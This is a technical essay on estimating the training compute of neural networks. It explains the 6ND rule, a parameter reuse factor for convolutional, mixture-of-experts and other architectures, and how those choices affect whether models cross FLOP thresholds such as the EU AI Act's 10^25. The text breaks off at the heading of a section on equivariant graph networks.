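# Estimating training compute for models that reuse their parameters, and what it means for FLOP thresholds

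## Training compute, parameters and the thresholds that use them

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a machine-learning model. Researchers use it to compare models and plan new ones, and some governments use it to pick out models for closer oversight. Developers often don't publish it, so outsiders estimate it, usually from the number of parameters and the amount of training data, which are easier to find. This method comes from work on language models and suits most of them. But it can underestimate compute by a factor of ten or more for models that use the same parameters repeatedly on each piece of data, such as image networks, networks that simulate atoms, and some language models that pass text through the same layers several times.

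### What a model does during training

A parameter, or weight, is a number inside the model that training adjusts. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (Hanada, 2026) begins with the example of fitting a curve so that it passes close to points on a graph. A straight line has two parameters, its slope and its height, and a cubic curve has four. Hanada writes that a neural network is conceptually the same as such a fit, but with many more parameters. GPT-3, the language model OpenAI published in 2020, has 175 billion.

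A parameter count doesn't describe a network's architecture, which determines which parameter multiplies which number and in what order. The smallest neural network in Hanada's notes, the perceptron, takes two inputs, multiplies each by its own weight, adds the results, adds a third parameter and outputs 1 if the total is above zero. (With weights of 1 and 1 and a third parameter of −1.5, the output is 1 only when both inputs are 1.) This takes two multiplications and two additions, and uses each of the three parameters exactly once. A larger network can use the same parameter more than once.

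An input unit is whatever piece of data one chooses to count. For a language model it is the token, a word or part of a word; for other models it may be an image or an atom. In *Predict before you train*, Uslu, Nachman and Ré (2026) trained transformers, the architecture behind most language models, on "jets", the sprays of particles from collisions in a particle accelerator. Their models treat each particle as a token, and a jet averages about 47.5 tokens. The same model therefore uses a typical parameter once per token and about 47 times per jet. Both counts are correct, so a statement about how often a model uses its parameters "per input" means little unless it specifies the input unit.

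Training runs through the network twice for each input. The forward pass computes the output, which is then scored by a formula called the loss, where a higher score means a worse answer. The backward pass works back through the network and computes how a slight change in each parameter would affect the loss. The training program then shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Hanada compares this to finding the bottom of a valley in the dark by repeatedly letting a ball roll a short way and stopping it. Both passes use operations, and the backward pass usually uses more.

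In practice, the program averages over a batch of inputs before it adjusts the parameters, and one epoch is a complete run through all the batches in the training data. Uslu and colleagues had about 1.06 billion jets and trained their five largest models on them for roughly 2.8 epochs, so each of those models processed some 3 billion jets. Compute depends on the 3 billion figure, because processing a jet takes as many operations the second time as the first. *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*, a guide from Epoch AI, a research institute that keeps a public database of AI models, multiplies the number of examples by the number of epochs for this reason. Someone who takes the dataset size from a paper and overlooks the epochs will underestimate compute even before considering the model's architecture.

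### FLOP and FLOP/s

A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is one basic calculation, such as an addition or a multiplication, on numbers in the format computers use for decimals. Chips often multiply two numbers and add a third in a single instruction. Some measuring tools count this as one operation, but Epoch AI counts it as two, as chip makers usually do when they state peak speeds.

FLOP measures an amount of work. FLOP per second, written FLOP/s, measures how fast a machine does it, and the two relate as distance does to speed. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, give the example of an NVIDIA A100, a chip common in AI training a few years ago, with a top speed of 312 trillion FLOP/s. If it ran at that speed for a week it would complete 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP. (Real training runs fall well short of top speed.)

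Writers use both "FLOPs" and "FLOPS" for amounts of computation and for speeds, which can cause confusion. A discussion on the forum LessWrong, *Avoid the abbreviation FLOPs, use FLOP or FLOP/s instead*, gives an example. Someone had written that the human brain uses about 10^16 "flops" and that GPT-3 needed about 10^23 for its training, "10 million times more than the human brain", and wondered why machines had not yet matched human intelligence. But the figure for the brain is almost certainly a speed and the figure for GPT-3 an amount. Dividing the amount by the speed gives ten million seconds, so on those numbers a brain would perform as many operations as GPT-3's training in about four months. The petaFLOP/s-day is also an amount, though its name looks like a speed. It is the computation a machine does in a day at 10^15 FLOP/s, or a little under 10^20 FLOP.

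Training compute varies widely among well-known models. Epoch AI estimates that AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, took 4.7 × 10^17 FLOP. Its estimate for the largest version of GPT-2, from 2019, is 1.9 × 10^21, and for AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, 3.0 × 10^21. GPT-3 took 3.1 × 10^23 and Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, about 5 × 10^26, roughly a billion times as much as AlexNet. Some of these estimates are rough. Across a range this wide, an error of 50 percent makes little difference, which is one reason people tolerate crude methods, but an error of a factor of thirty is large enough to matter.

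### Why people count it

The main reason is that, within one family of models, performance has improved predictably with more compute. Researchers describe this pattern with scaling laws, which are curves that relate a model's loss to its size, data and compute. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that a developer can use them to estimate how much better a larger model will perform before paying for a training run that may cost tens of millions of dollars.

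Uslu and colleagues tested this by training many small models on budgets between 3 × 10^15 and 3 × 10^18 FLOP and fitting a curve to 136 results, one for each combination of budget and model size. After fitting the curve, they trained five larger models, the largest on 113 times the biggest budget used to fit it. All five had losses within one percent of the predicted values. For the largest, with 397 million parameters, the predicted loss was 0.7567 and the measured loss was 0.7583. Models with lower loss also did better on two standard tasks that involve identifying the kind of particle that produced a jet.

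That success depended on holding almost everything else fixed. The models shared one design and, apart from details such as batch size, one training recipe. Uslu and colleagues also compared their largest model with OmniLearned, a model of similar size trained on the same jets, whose design builds in some knowledge of physics. The two performed about equally well on most measures, but the researchers did not claim that their curve would describe OmniLearned, and they recommended testing each family separately. On their curve, extra data also lowers the loss much more slowly than on the curves for language models.

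*Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) warns that scaling laws do not have the status of physical laws, and that even the shape of the curves may be an artefact of how people fit them. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), however, reports that with careful tuning, regular curves appear even in models of a few million parameters, though one has to extrapolate them with care. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) notes that the work developers do on a model after its main training run, such as teaching it to follow instructions, can change its performance substantially while the compute of the main run stays the same.

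The relationship is looser across models from different developers, but it still holds. Denain (2025), in *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute*, found the trend described in the title, but it excluded many of the best models, including OpenAI's o1, because they had no compute estimates. The reliability of any such study also depends on the quality of the estimates it uses.

Compute can also be estimated before training starts, because it follows from the architecture and the quantity of data, which the developer has already settled. A score on a test of dangerous skills requires a model to test, and a count of users requires a product. Heim and Koessler observe that companies have good reason to work out compute in advance, because a leading model can occupy tens of thousands of chips. In *Recital 112* of the AI Act, EU legislators reasoned that developers allocate their computing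 resources upfront and so can know, before training ends, whether a model will cross the law's threshold.

Some laws therefore set thresholds in FLOP. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. Forecasters try to estimate how many models will cross such thresholds and when. In *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in April that tens of models would probably pass the EU's threshold within months.

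### Same parameters, same data, thirty times the compute

Suppose two laboratories each train a model to predict the energy of materials. Both models have ten million parameters and are trained on one billion atoms, counting repeats. The first model uses each parameter once per atom, while the second uses each parameter thirty times per atom, perhaps because it runs the same calculation for each of the atom's thirty nearest neighbours.

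In the forward passes, the first model uses each of its ten million parameters once for each of a billion atoms, or 10^16 uses in total. The second model's total is 3 × 10^17. If each use takes the same few operations in both models, and the backward pass grows in proportion to the forward pass, the second model takes thirty times as much compute to train. On the same chips, running equally efficiently, it also takes thirty times as long. A table that listed only parameters and data would not show this difference.

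For models this small, the difference matters mainly for the cost of training. But a much larger pair could have the same thirtyfold gap. If the first model took 10^24 FLOP to train, the second would take 3 × 10^25, and only the second would exceed the EU's threshold. An estimate from parameters and data alone would put both at 10^24.

The number of parameters determines how much a computer has to store, but compute also depends on how often the network uses each parameter. Parameters can also take up storage while adding little compute. For example, many language models begin with a word embedding, a table that holds a list of numbers for each word or word fragment. The model looks up the row it needs and does no arithmetic with the rest. In Epoch AI's worked example, a 2017 transformer with a vocabulary of 30,000, this table holds about 31 million parameters, and Epoch AI counts the lookup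 as zero operations.

Training compute is commonly estimated from the parameter count using a fixed number of operations per parameter per token. This assumes that the network uses each parameter about once per input unit. Epoch AI states this condition, recommending the parameter count as a guide to operations only where "there is no parameter sharing", and names convolutional networks, the classic design for images, as an exception. Other sources often omit the condition. *Small-Scale Experiments* states that compute must be proportional to parameters times data because a network runs on every training example, and *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* gives the same relation.

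The proportionality usually holds within one family of models. If every model in a family uses each parameter thirty times, it still holds, but with a constant thirty times larger. On a chart of that family alone, a wrong constant moves every point by the same factor and leaves the trend unchanged. The error matters when someone applies the constant for language models to a different architecture and then compares the result with a language model, or with a fixed threshold such as 10^25 FLOP.

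## The rule of six operations per parameter per token

The formula C = 6 × N × D, or 6ND for short, estimates training compute from a parameter count. C is training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens the model processes in training, including repeats. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) used the formula to compare transformers with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters, and it has since become the standard estimate for language models. The six is the number of operations per parameter when one token goes through the network and back.

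### Two operations forward, four backward

A transformer represents each token as a list of numbers. The length of the list is the model's width, d, which is 16,384 in Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, released in 2024. Most of the network's computation is multiplying these lists by matrices, which are grids of parameters. Each output number is a weighted sum of all the input numbers, with the parameters as weights. For example, a matrix that turns three numbers into two has six parameters. Each parameter multiplies one input, and the computer adds the result to a running total, so using the matrix takes six multiplications and six additions. That is two operations per parameter, so a forward pass through a network of such matrices with N parameters takes about 2N FLOP per token.

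The backward pass starts at the loss and goes through the matrices in reverse order. By the time the pass reaches a matrix, the program has already computed a gradient for each of the matrix's outputs, which is how much the loss would change if that output rose slightly. The program uses these gradients to compute gradients for the matrix's parameters and for its inputs.

Suppose a parameter w multiplied an input x to help compute an output y. For each token, the gradient for w is x times the gradient for y, and the program adds it to a total for w over the batch. This takes one multiplication and one addition. The input x also contributed to every other output of the matrix, so the program computes its gradient by multiplying each output's gradient by the parameter that links x to that output, then adding the products. This takes another multiplication and addition per parameter. The program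 needs the parameter gradients to adjust the matrix and the input gradients to continue to the previous matrix.

*All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, a chapter of the online textbook *How To Scale Your Model*, gives the same derivation in matrix form. If X holds the inputs, W the parameters and G the gradients for the outputs, the forward pass computes XW, and the backward pass computes XᵀG and GWᵀ, where ᵀ denotes the transpose. All three products take the same number of operations, so the forward pass takes 2N per token, the backward pass 4N, and the two together 6N.

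For example, the largest particle-jet model trained by Uslu and colleagues has 397 million parameters and processed about 3 billion jets of about 47.5 tokens each, or 1.4 × 10^11 tokens. Six times 397 million times 1.4 × 10^11 is about 3.4 × 10^20 FLOP, which agrees with the budget they report. Using the number of jets instead of the number of tokens would give 7 × 10^18 FLOP, which is about 47 times too low.

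### When the backward pass costs more or less

Marius Hobbhahn and Jaime Sevilla of Epoch AI worked out when the backward pass takes twice as many operations as the forward pass. The first layer is an exception. Its inputs are the data, so there is no earlier layer that needs their gradients. The program can skip computing them, which makes that layer's ratio of backward to forward operations 1:1. This matters only if the first layer accounts for most of the computation. One of their test networks fed a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels straight into 4,096 units, which put 99.9 percent of its parameters in the first layer. With large batches, its overall ratio approached 1:1.

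The ratio can also rise to 3:1, because the program has to change the parameters after computing the gradients. In the simplest training method, this update takes two operations per parameter, a multiplication by the step size and an addition, and happens once per batch. If the batch is a single input, the update takes as many operations as a forward pass, so the backward side comes to 6N, against 2N for the forward pass. Hobbhahn and Sevilla measured this ratio in a network with one input number and nearly all its parameters in later layers, and it fell to 2:1 as they enlarged the batch. Their measurements agree with the arithmetic but are weaker evidence, because they counted operations with an NVIDIA tool that they knew to be unreliable for some operations, though they corrected for the errors they found.

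Large language models are far from either extreme. Adam, a more elaborate update method that many developers use, takes about 18 operations per parameter. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's report on the Llama models, the batches for the 405-billion-parameter model eventually held 16 million tokens. For every 18 operations spent on updating a parameter, the forward and backward passes spent about 96 million. Even at the extremes that Hobbhahn and Sevilla describe, total compute would be 4ND or 8ND, so the backward pass alone can't make the rule wrong by a large factor. (Some models that run the same layers several times carry the backward pass through only some of the repeats, which also lowers the ratio.)

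Frozen parameters, which are used in the computation but not updated, are a more common exception to the rule. In *Training Compute Thresholds – Key Considerations for the EU AI Act*, a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC), Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) count four operations per token for a frozen parameter. The program skips the parameter's own gradient but still computes the input gradients needed to train parameters earlier in the network.

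This means some methods save less compute than one might expect. In low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a developer leaves the original matrices unchanged and trains a pair of much smaller matrices alongside each one. Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* reports that the smallest version of this method trains 3 million parameters on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, or about 0.04 percent of the total. Yet Hugging Face's *LoRA Without Regret*, a guide to reproducing those experiments, puts the compute at about 67 percent of what ordinary fine-tuning takes, which is four operations out of six.

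Reinforcement learning, in which a model produces text and then learns from a score, takes more than six operations per parameter per generated token. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) counts one forward pass to generate the text, another in which a reference model evaluates it, and then ordinary training on it. If the reference model is the same size, the total is 2N + 2N + 6N, or 10N operations per generated token.

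### Every parameter once per token

The derivation counts one multiplication per parameter per token in the forward pass, so the rule holds only for networks that use every parameter exactly once per token. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* states this condition when it justifies the formula for its own models, which are dense transformers in which every parameter outside the embedding table is active for every token.

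A mixture-of-experts model has many alternative blocks in each layer and sends each token through only a few of them, so it uses only some of its parameters for each token. N should therefore be the number of active parameters, those used to process a given token, as Erben and colleagues recommend. Qwen3-30B-A3B, as its name indicates, has about 30 billion parameters, of which about 3 billion are active. Setting N to 30 billion would overestimate its compute about tenfold.

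The embedding table causes a smaller problem. Kaplan and colleagues left it out of N because this gave much cleaner scaling laws. Looking up rows adds almost no compute, but their models also use the table at the end of the network to compute a score for every entry in the vocabulary, and they left out that compute too. With their vocabulary of 50,257, a model with 12 layers and a width of 768 has about 85 million parameters outside the table and 39 million in it, so the omission is substantial. For Llama 3.1 405B, the table holds about 2.1 billion parameters, roughly half a percent of the total.

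The omission matters less as models grow, so it can change the shape of a scaling curve as well as shift it. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) cites earlier work which found that ignoring embedding parameters and their operations biases estimates for small models. That work identified this bias as a main reason studies have reported different values for the exponent, which describes how fast loss falls as compute grows. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) fitted the same kind of curve with three compute formulas: one that excludes embeddings, one that includes them, and one that also counts attention operations. The exponent ranged from 0.065 to 0.074 across the three.

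### What attention adds

Attention lets each token in a transformer draw on the other tokens in the text. The network computes three lists of numbers for every token, called the query, the key and the value. It multiplies the token's query by the key of each other token to measure relevance, then uses those measures as weights in a sum of the values. The matrices that produce the queries, keys and values contain parameters, so 6ND counts their operations. The comparison and the weighted sum multiply only numbers computed from the text, so their operations can't be calculated from a parameter count, and 6ND omits them.

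In one layer, attention compares a token with n others, where n is the length of the text in tokens. This takes n dot products of vectors of length d, at 2d operations each, or 2nd in total. The weighted sum takes another 2nd. *OCCAM* (2026), which estimates compute for models of biological cells, gives the equivalent count of 2n²d for each step over the whole text. In most language models, however, a token can draw only on itself and earlier tokens, which make up about half the text on average, so the two steps together take about 2nd operations per token.

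A standard layer has four attention matrices of d by d parameters and two larger matrices of d by 4d, for a total of 12d² parameters and 24d² operations per token. Dividing the attention term, 2nd, by 24d² gives n/(12d). This fraction also holds for training as a whole, because the backward pass takes about twice as many operations as the forward pass for both terms. Kaplan and colleagues stated the condition in this form in 2020 and dropped the attention term because most of their models were much wider than n/12. Their texts were 1,024 tokens long, so the term adds about 5 percent for a model with a width of 1,600 and 67 percent for one of their small models, with a width of 128.

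The table gives n/(12d) for three widths and three text lengths, as a percentage of the operations that 6ND counts.

| Width | 1,024 tokens | 8,192 tokens | 131,072 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 8% | 67% | 1,067% |
| 4,096 (Llama 3.1 8B) | 2% | 17% | 267% |
| 16,384 (Llama 3.1 405B) | 0.5% | 4% | 67% |

Attention becomes a significant share of training compute at shorter text lengths in small models than in large ones. *ForgeTrain* (2026) counts operations one by one for a model with half a billion parameters, and finds that attention takes 18.8 percent of all training compute at 4,096 tokens. It treats normalisation, the simple functions between matrices and the parameter updates as negligible in FLOP, although they take measurable time.

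Published formulas for attention differ by up to a factor of two, mainly because some count the full square of token pairs and others count only the half that a language model needs. *CWM* (2025), a paper on a language model for code, uses a term that works out to n/(12d). *How To Scale Your Model* gives n/(8d) because it counts the full square but also assumes a layer with 16d² parameters. *Dynamic Short Convolutions Improve Transformers* (2026) also counts the full square, which puts attention at 25 to 47 percent of training compute in its small models at 4,096 tokens. Counting only the half would lower this to roughly 14 to 31 percent, still too much to ignore.

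The error doesn't always cancel when researchers compare models of the same size. *Revisiting the 16x Pretraining Compute Gap between Diffusion and Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) compares ordinary language models with diffusion models, which fill in hidden words using the text on both sides. These diffusion models need attention over the full square of token pairs, so their attention takes about twice as much compute, and in the smallest ones it accounts for about 30 percent of training compute. The paper counts the actual operations because the 6ND rule would give both kinds of model the same compute, making the diffusion models look more efficient than they are.

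### The rule applied to Llama 3.1 405B

Meta disclosed enough about Llama 3.1 405B to check the rule on a model above the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. The model has 405 billion parameters and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens, so 6ND gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, which matches the figure Meta reports. Erben and colleagues compare this with a more detailed calculation that accounts for text length and gives 4.06 × 10^25 FLOP, a difference of about 6 percent.

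The n/(12d) term reproduces their result. They assume that about 5 percent of the training used texts of 131,000 tokens and the rest used texts of about 8,000. The table gives 67 percent extra for the long texts and 4 percent for the others, for a weighted average of about 7 percent. Adding 7 percent to 3.8 × 10^25 gives 4.07 × 10^25.

The detailed figure is probably a little high. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* describes a long-text phase of about 800 billion tokens, or 5 percent of the total, but Meta lengthened the texts in six stages, so not all of those tokens were in full-length texts. Meta also stopped tokens from drawing on unrelated documents packed into the same stretch of text, which reduces the computation if the software skips the blocked pairs of tokens. Both figures are calculations, so their agreement shows that attention was a small part of this run's compute but doesn't independently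 confirm the factor of six.

Attention was a small part of the compute because Meta left long texts until the end of training. Meta explains in its report that it did this because the compute for attention grows with the square of the text's length. If Meta had used texts of 131,072 tokens throughout, the same formula would give about 6.3 × 10^25 FLOP, while 6ND would still give 3.8 × 10^25.

### When the rule is safe

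The accuracy of 6ND depends mainly on text length when a transformer runs each layer once per token, N counts only active parameters, batches are large and no parameters are frozen. If the average text length, n, is no greater than the model's width, d, attention adds at most about 8 percent to the estimate. For longer texts, one can multiply 6ND by 1 + n/(12d). Erben and colleagues recommend the plain rule for most training phases, and a finer formula if developers come to train mainly on texts of more than 100,000 tokens. The European Commission's guidelines on the AI Act also use the rule. An error of 6 or 7 percent could change a model's legal position only if its compute was already close to the threshold.

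Reusing parameters can cause a much larger error, such as the thirtyfold gap between the two materials models described earlier. The general estimate is C = 6 × r × N × D, where the reuse factor r is the average number of times the forward pass uses a parameter per input unit.

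## The reuse factor, or how often each parameter is used

The six in 6ND is the number of operations per use of a parameter. If the network uses the same parameter thirty times on one input unit, the program does all six operations thirty times and adds the thirty parameter gradients together. With a reuse factor of r, training therefore takes

C = 6 × r × N × D

Training takes about 6rND FLOP, where r is the reuse factor, and 6ND is the special case where r = 1. The update after each batch accounts for an even smaller share of the compute than in a language model, because the program changes each parameter once per batch, however often the network has used it.

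Few networks use all their parameters equally often, so it is usually easier to go layer by layer:

C = 6 × D × (n₁u₁ + n₂u₂ + n₃u₃ + …)

Here n₁ is the number of parameters in the first layer, u₁ is the number of times the network uses each of them per input unit, and so on for the other layers. Dividing the sum in brackets by N gives r, so r is an average over parameters, not layers. Suppose one layer has 1,000 parameters used 500 times each, and another has a million parameters used once each. The sum is 1.5 million and r is about 1.5, whereas averaging over the two layers would give about 250.

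### Connections and κ

Epoch AI's rule of thumb is that a forward pass takes about twice as many operations as the network has connections. This already accounts for reuse, because each use of a parameter makes one connection between a number going into a layer and a number coming out. A network therefore has r × N connections per input unit. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the documentation for its database of models, uses this rule to calculate training compute, which comes to 6ND for transformer language models. The formula with r is the same calculation, but it starts from N, which papers report much more often than the number of connections.

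Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025), in *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*, write the estimate as C ≈ 3κND. Their models predict the energy of a molecule and the forces on its atoms. The constant κ (kappa) is the number of forward-pass operations per parameter per input unit, so κ = 2r, and a network made of ordinary dense layers has a κ of about 2. They measured κ instead of deriving it from each network's design. They recorded the operations for models of several sizes on varying amounts of data, plotted the totals against N × D and took the slope. The slope was about 2 for their plainest network and higher for the equivariant ones.

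A κ measured this way includes operations that use no parameters, such as the comparisons between tokens in attention. Half of κ is therefore a little more than the literal number of uses, but it is better for estimating compute because those operations also take up time on the chip. The same is true of an r calculated by dividing a published forward-pass count by 2N. An r calculated by counting uses in the architecture leaves these operations out, so one has to add attention separately, as with 6ND.

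### Counting in matching units

The value of r depends on the unit that D counts. For a transformer, r is 1 if D counts tokens and 8,192 if D counts texts of 8,192 tokens each. Counting texts while setting r to 1 would make the estimate too low by a factor of about 8,000. Counting particle jets instead of particles is the same kind of error.

This mistake is unlikely with language models, because nearly everyone counts tokens, but it is easier to make in fields without a standard unit. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh trained on 34 million molecules containing about 920 million atoms, or 27 atoms per molecule. They treat each atom as a token, so their κ is per atom. A reader who combined it with the number of molecules would underestimate compute 27-fold.

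The estimate must also use the same N that r was calculated with, because r is an average over the parameters in N. Leaving a group of parameters out of N changes r, unless the network uses that group exactly as often as the rest.

### Parameters that most inputs don't use

A language model only looks up rows in its embedding table, so r for those parameters is effectively zero. (If it also uses the whole table at the end, to score every entry in the vocabulary, r is 1.)

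The 2017 transformer in Epoch AI's worked example has two such lookup tables, which hold about 62 million of its 210 million parameters. Epoch AI adds up the operations in the model's layers and gets 3.1 × 10^8 FLOP per token for the forward pass. Dividing by 2N gives an r of 0.74, so 6ND would overestimate the compute by about a third if N included all the parameters. Without the two tables in N, r is close to 1.

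Some recent models have far larger tables. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), a report by the Chinese company DeepSeek on its model of that name, describes a component called Engram with 196 billion parameters. Engram stores rows of numbers for runs of two, three or four tokens, and the model looks up the rows for the run that ends at the current token. Based on the dimensions in the report, the model reads 12,288 numbers per token, about one in 16 million of those in the tables.

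The rest of the model is a mixture of experts with 552 billion parameters. Each layer has 384 alternative blocks, called experts, and each token passes through six of them plus one more that all tokens share. DeepSeek gives two figures for active parameters per token, 8 billion when the model processes a prompt and 16 billion when it generates text. The prompt figure is lower because most prompt tokens can skip the second half of the network. Training compute should be estimated with the 16 billion figure, because in training the model must predict the next token at every position, which requires both halves.

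DeepSeek trained the model on 45 trillion tokens. With 16 billion active parameters, the estimate is 6 × 16 billion × 45 trillion, or 4.3 × 10^24 FLOP. With all 748 billion stored parameters, it would be 2.0 × 10^26 FLOP, which is 47 times as much and 20 times the EU's threshold of 10^25. The lower estimate leaves out attention and the later stages of training, but these would have to more than double the total to bring it to the threshold.

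*Kimi K2* (2025) describes a model from another Chinese developer, Moonshot, with 32 billion active parameters out of 1 trillion, trained on 15.5 trillion tokens. The compute estimate is 3.0 × 10^24 FLOP if N counts only active parameters and 9.3 × 10^25 if it counts all of them, so the choice of N again determines which side of the threshold the estimate falls on. The largest model in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) activates 49 billion of its 1.6 trillion parameters, about the same proportion as Kimi K2.

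For such an estimate, one can either set N to the active parameters and r to 1, or set N to all the stored parameters and r to the active share, which is about 0.02 for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and 0.03 for Kimi K2. The two methods are equivalent, but combining them, for example by using 16 billion for N and 0.02 for r, would apply the same reduction twice. Erben and colleagues also apply the first method to a finer kind of sparsity, NVIDIA's "2:4" pattern. Half of the parameters in each small group are zero and the chip can skip them, so Erben and colleagues count only the other half.

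Parameter counts can therefore overstate or understate a model's compute. *The Efficiency Misnomer* (Dehghani, Arnab and colleagues, 2021) compared ordinary transformers with two variants. The Switch Transformer, a mixture of experts, performed poorly for its number of parameters but well for its FLOP. The Universal Transformer, which passes its input through the same layer repeatedly, performed well for its number of parameters but less well for its FLOP. Researchers often match parameter counts to make comparisons fair, but the paper notes that one model may still be much slower than the other.

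A model can also combine the two effects. *Tying the Loop* (2026) proposes sharing experts between the layers of a mixture-of-experts model, which reduces the number of distinct parameters but leaves the compute per token unchanged. Suppose each of four layers has its own 128 experts and sends each token through 8 of them. The model then uses each expert an average of 8/128, or about 0.06, times per token. If the four layers share one set of 128 experts, the model has a quarter as many expert parameters and uses each expert an average of 32/128, or 0.25, times per token.

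The usual shortcut of counting active parameters can underestimate compute when a model's layers share experts. If two layers choose the same expert for a token, a count of distinct active parameters includes that expert once, although the model does the arithmetic twice. Counting every use of a parameter avoids this error.

### Convolutions

A convolutional layer applies the same small filter across an image. The filter is a block of weights that might cover three by three pixels in every channel (a colour image has three channels, and later layers usually have many more). At each position, the layer multiplies each weight by the number beneath it and adds the products to get one output number. It therefore uses each weight once per position, so a layer that applies its filters at 40,000 positions has an r of 40,000 per image.

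Older image networks usually end with a few fully connected layers, in which every link between an input and an output has its own weight, which the network uses once per image. *One weird trick for parallelizing convolutional neural networks* (2014) estimates that convolutional layers account for about 5 percent of a typical network's parameters and 90 to 95 percent of its computation, and that fully connected layers account for the rest. By these proportions, the network uses a convolutional weight roughly 170 to 360 times as often as a fully connected one.

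Figures for AlexNet, the 2012 image classifier, fall within that range. *Ristretto* (2016), a thesis on running such networks on cheaper hardware, gives 2.15 billion operations per image for the convolutional layers and 117 million for everything else. The parameters take up 250 megabytes, 235 of them for the fully connected layers. At four bytes each, the usual format at the time, that is about 59 million fully connected parameters and 4 million convolutional ones. The fully connected layers take two operations per parameter, so r is 1, as expected. The convolutional layers take about 570, so r is about 290. For the whole network r is only 18, because most of the parameters are in the layers that use them once.

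*Compute and Energy Consumption Trends in Deep Learning Inference* (Desislavov, Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo, 2021) collects parameter counts and forward-pass operation counts for many image networks. The last column of the table below is the number of forward-pass operations divided by twice the number of parameters.

| Network | Parameters (millions) | Forward pass (billion FLOP per image) | r per image |
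|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet (2012) | 61 | 1.42 | 12 |
| VGG-16 (2014) | 138 | 31.0 | 112 |
| GoogLeNet (2014) | 6.8 | 3.0 | 221 |
| ResNet-50 (2015) | 26 | 7.6 | 146 |
| MobileNet (2017) | 4.2 | 1.14 | 136 |

AlexNet's r is lower here than in *Ristretto*, probably because the two sources counted different versions of the network. If D is the number of images, 6ND would underestimate the training compute of these networks by the factor in the last column. It would also put some of them in the wrong order. For example, GoogLeNet has about a ninth of AlexNet's parameters but takes twice as many operations per image.

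Image size also affects r. Doubling an image's height and width quadruples the number of positions, and therefore r, for the convolutional layers without adding parameters. Desislavov and colleagues found a correlation of 0.994 between parameters and operations for transformers, but only 0.772 for convolutional networks. They think the correlation for convolutional networks would be even lower if developers of larger networks didn't also tend to use larger images.

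Two reporting practices can lead to errors in calculating r from a published paper. Computer vision researchers often count a multiplication and the addition that follows it as one operation, which would halve r, so Desislavov and colleagues doubled such figures before using them. Papers also sometimes give results for several image sizes without making clear which one the operation count refers to. The figures in the table are for the image size at which each network makes its predictions, though developers sometimes train at a different size.

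One could also count pixels instead of images. ResNet-50 usually takes images of 224 by 224 pixels, or about 50,000 pixels, so its r is about 0.003 per pixel. Whether the network's r is far above or far below one therefore depends on the unit.

### A worked example, recalculated

Epoch AI's guide to estimating compute includes an example network with three kinds of layer. The input is a sequence of 20 images on average, each 400 by 400 pixels with five channels. A convolutional layer with 16 filters processes each image. Each filter covers 5 by 5 pixels in all five channels and moves two pixels at a time. The result goes to an LSTM, a recurrent layer that processes the images in order and carries a memory from each one to the next. At the end of the sequence, a fully connected layer turns the LSTM's 256 outputs into 10.

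The 16 filters have 16 × 5 × 5 × 5 = 2,000 weights. The filters move two pixels at a time, so each weight is used at 200 × 200 = 40,000 positions per image. At two operations per use, the layer takes 1.6 × 10^8 FLOP per image. The convolutional layer outputs 200 × 200 × 16 = 640,000 numbers. The LSTM combines these with its 256 remembered values using four matrices, which together have about 656 million weights, each used once per image.

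| Layer | Parameters | Uses per image | Forward pass (FLOP per image) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 2,000 | 40,000 | 1.6 × 10^8 |
| LSTM | 656 million | 1 | 1.31 × 10^9 |
| Fully connected | 2,560 | 1/20 | 256 |

The three layers add up to 1.47 × 10^9 FLOP per image. Training runs for 10 epochs of 100 batches, with 128 sequences in a batch and 20 images in a sequence, so D is 2.56 million images. Multiplying by three for the forward and backward passes gives 1.1 × 10^16 FLOP. (The program can skip the input gradients for the convolutional layer, since it comes first, but this lowers the total by only 4 percent.)

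The published total is 7.9 × 10^18, about 700 times higher. The difference comes from the convolutional layer, for which the example gives 1.024 × 10^12 FLOP per image instead of 1.6 × 10^8. The formula for a convolution in the guide's table of layers multiplies the area of the image by the area of the filter, 400 × 400 × 5 × 5. The formula in the example squares the area of the image and omits the area of the filter, which makes the layer's FLOP 6,400 times too large (160,000 / 25).

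The slip also makes the convolutional layer appear to account for nearly all the operations, and the published example ignores the LSTM. With the corrected figure, the LSTM accounts for 89 percent of the operations. Because the LSTM also has nearly all the parameters, r for the whole network is only 1.12 per image, and 6ND with D in images gives 1.0 × 10^16 FLOP, about 11 percent too low. The convolutional layer uses each of its weights 40,000 times, but it has only 2,000 weights, so it has little effect on the total.

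The table of layers in Epoch AI's current documentation contains the formula with the squared image area, which would give a figure about 5,600 times too high for a 3 by 3 pixel filter on a 224 by 224 image. Epoch AI doesn't always need the formula, because it uses the forward-pass count from a model's paper when there is one. Its estimate for AlexNet shows no sign of the error. AlexNet's developers trained it for about 90 epochs on 1.2 million images. At 1.42 billion operations per forward pass, times three, this comes to 4.6 × 10^17 FLOP, close to Epoch AI's figure of 4.7 × 10^17.

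## Why equivariant graph networks do more operations per parameter

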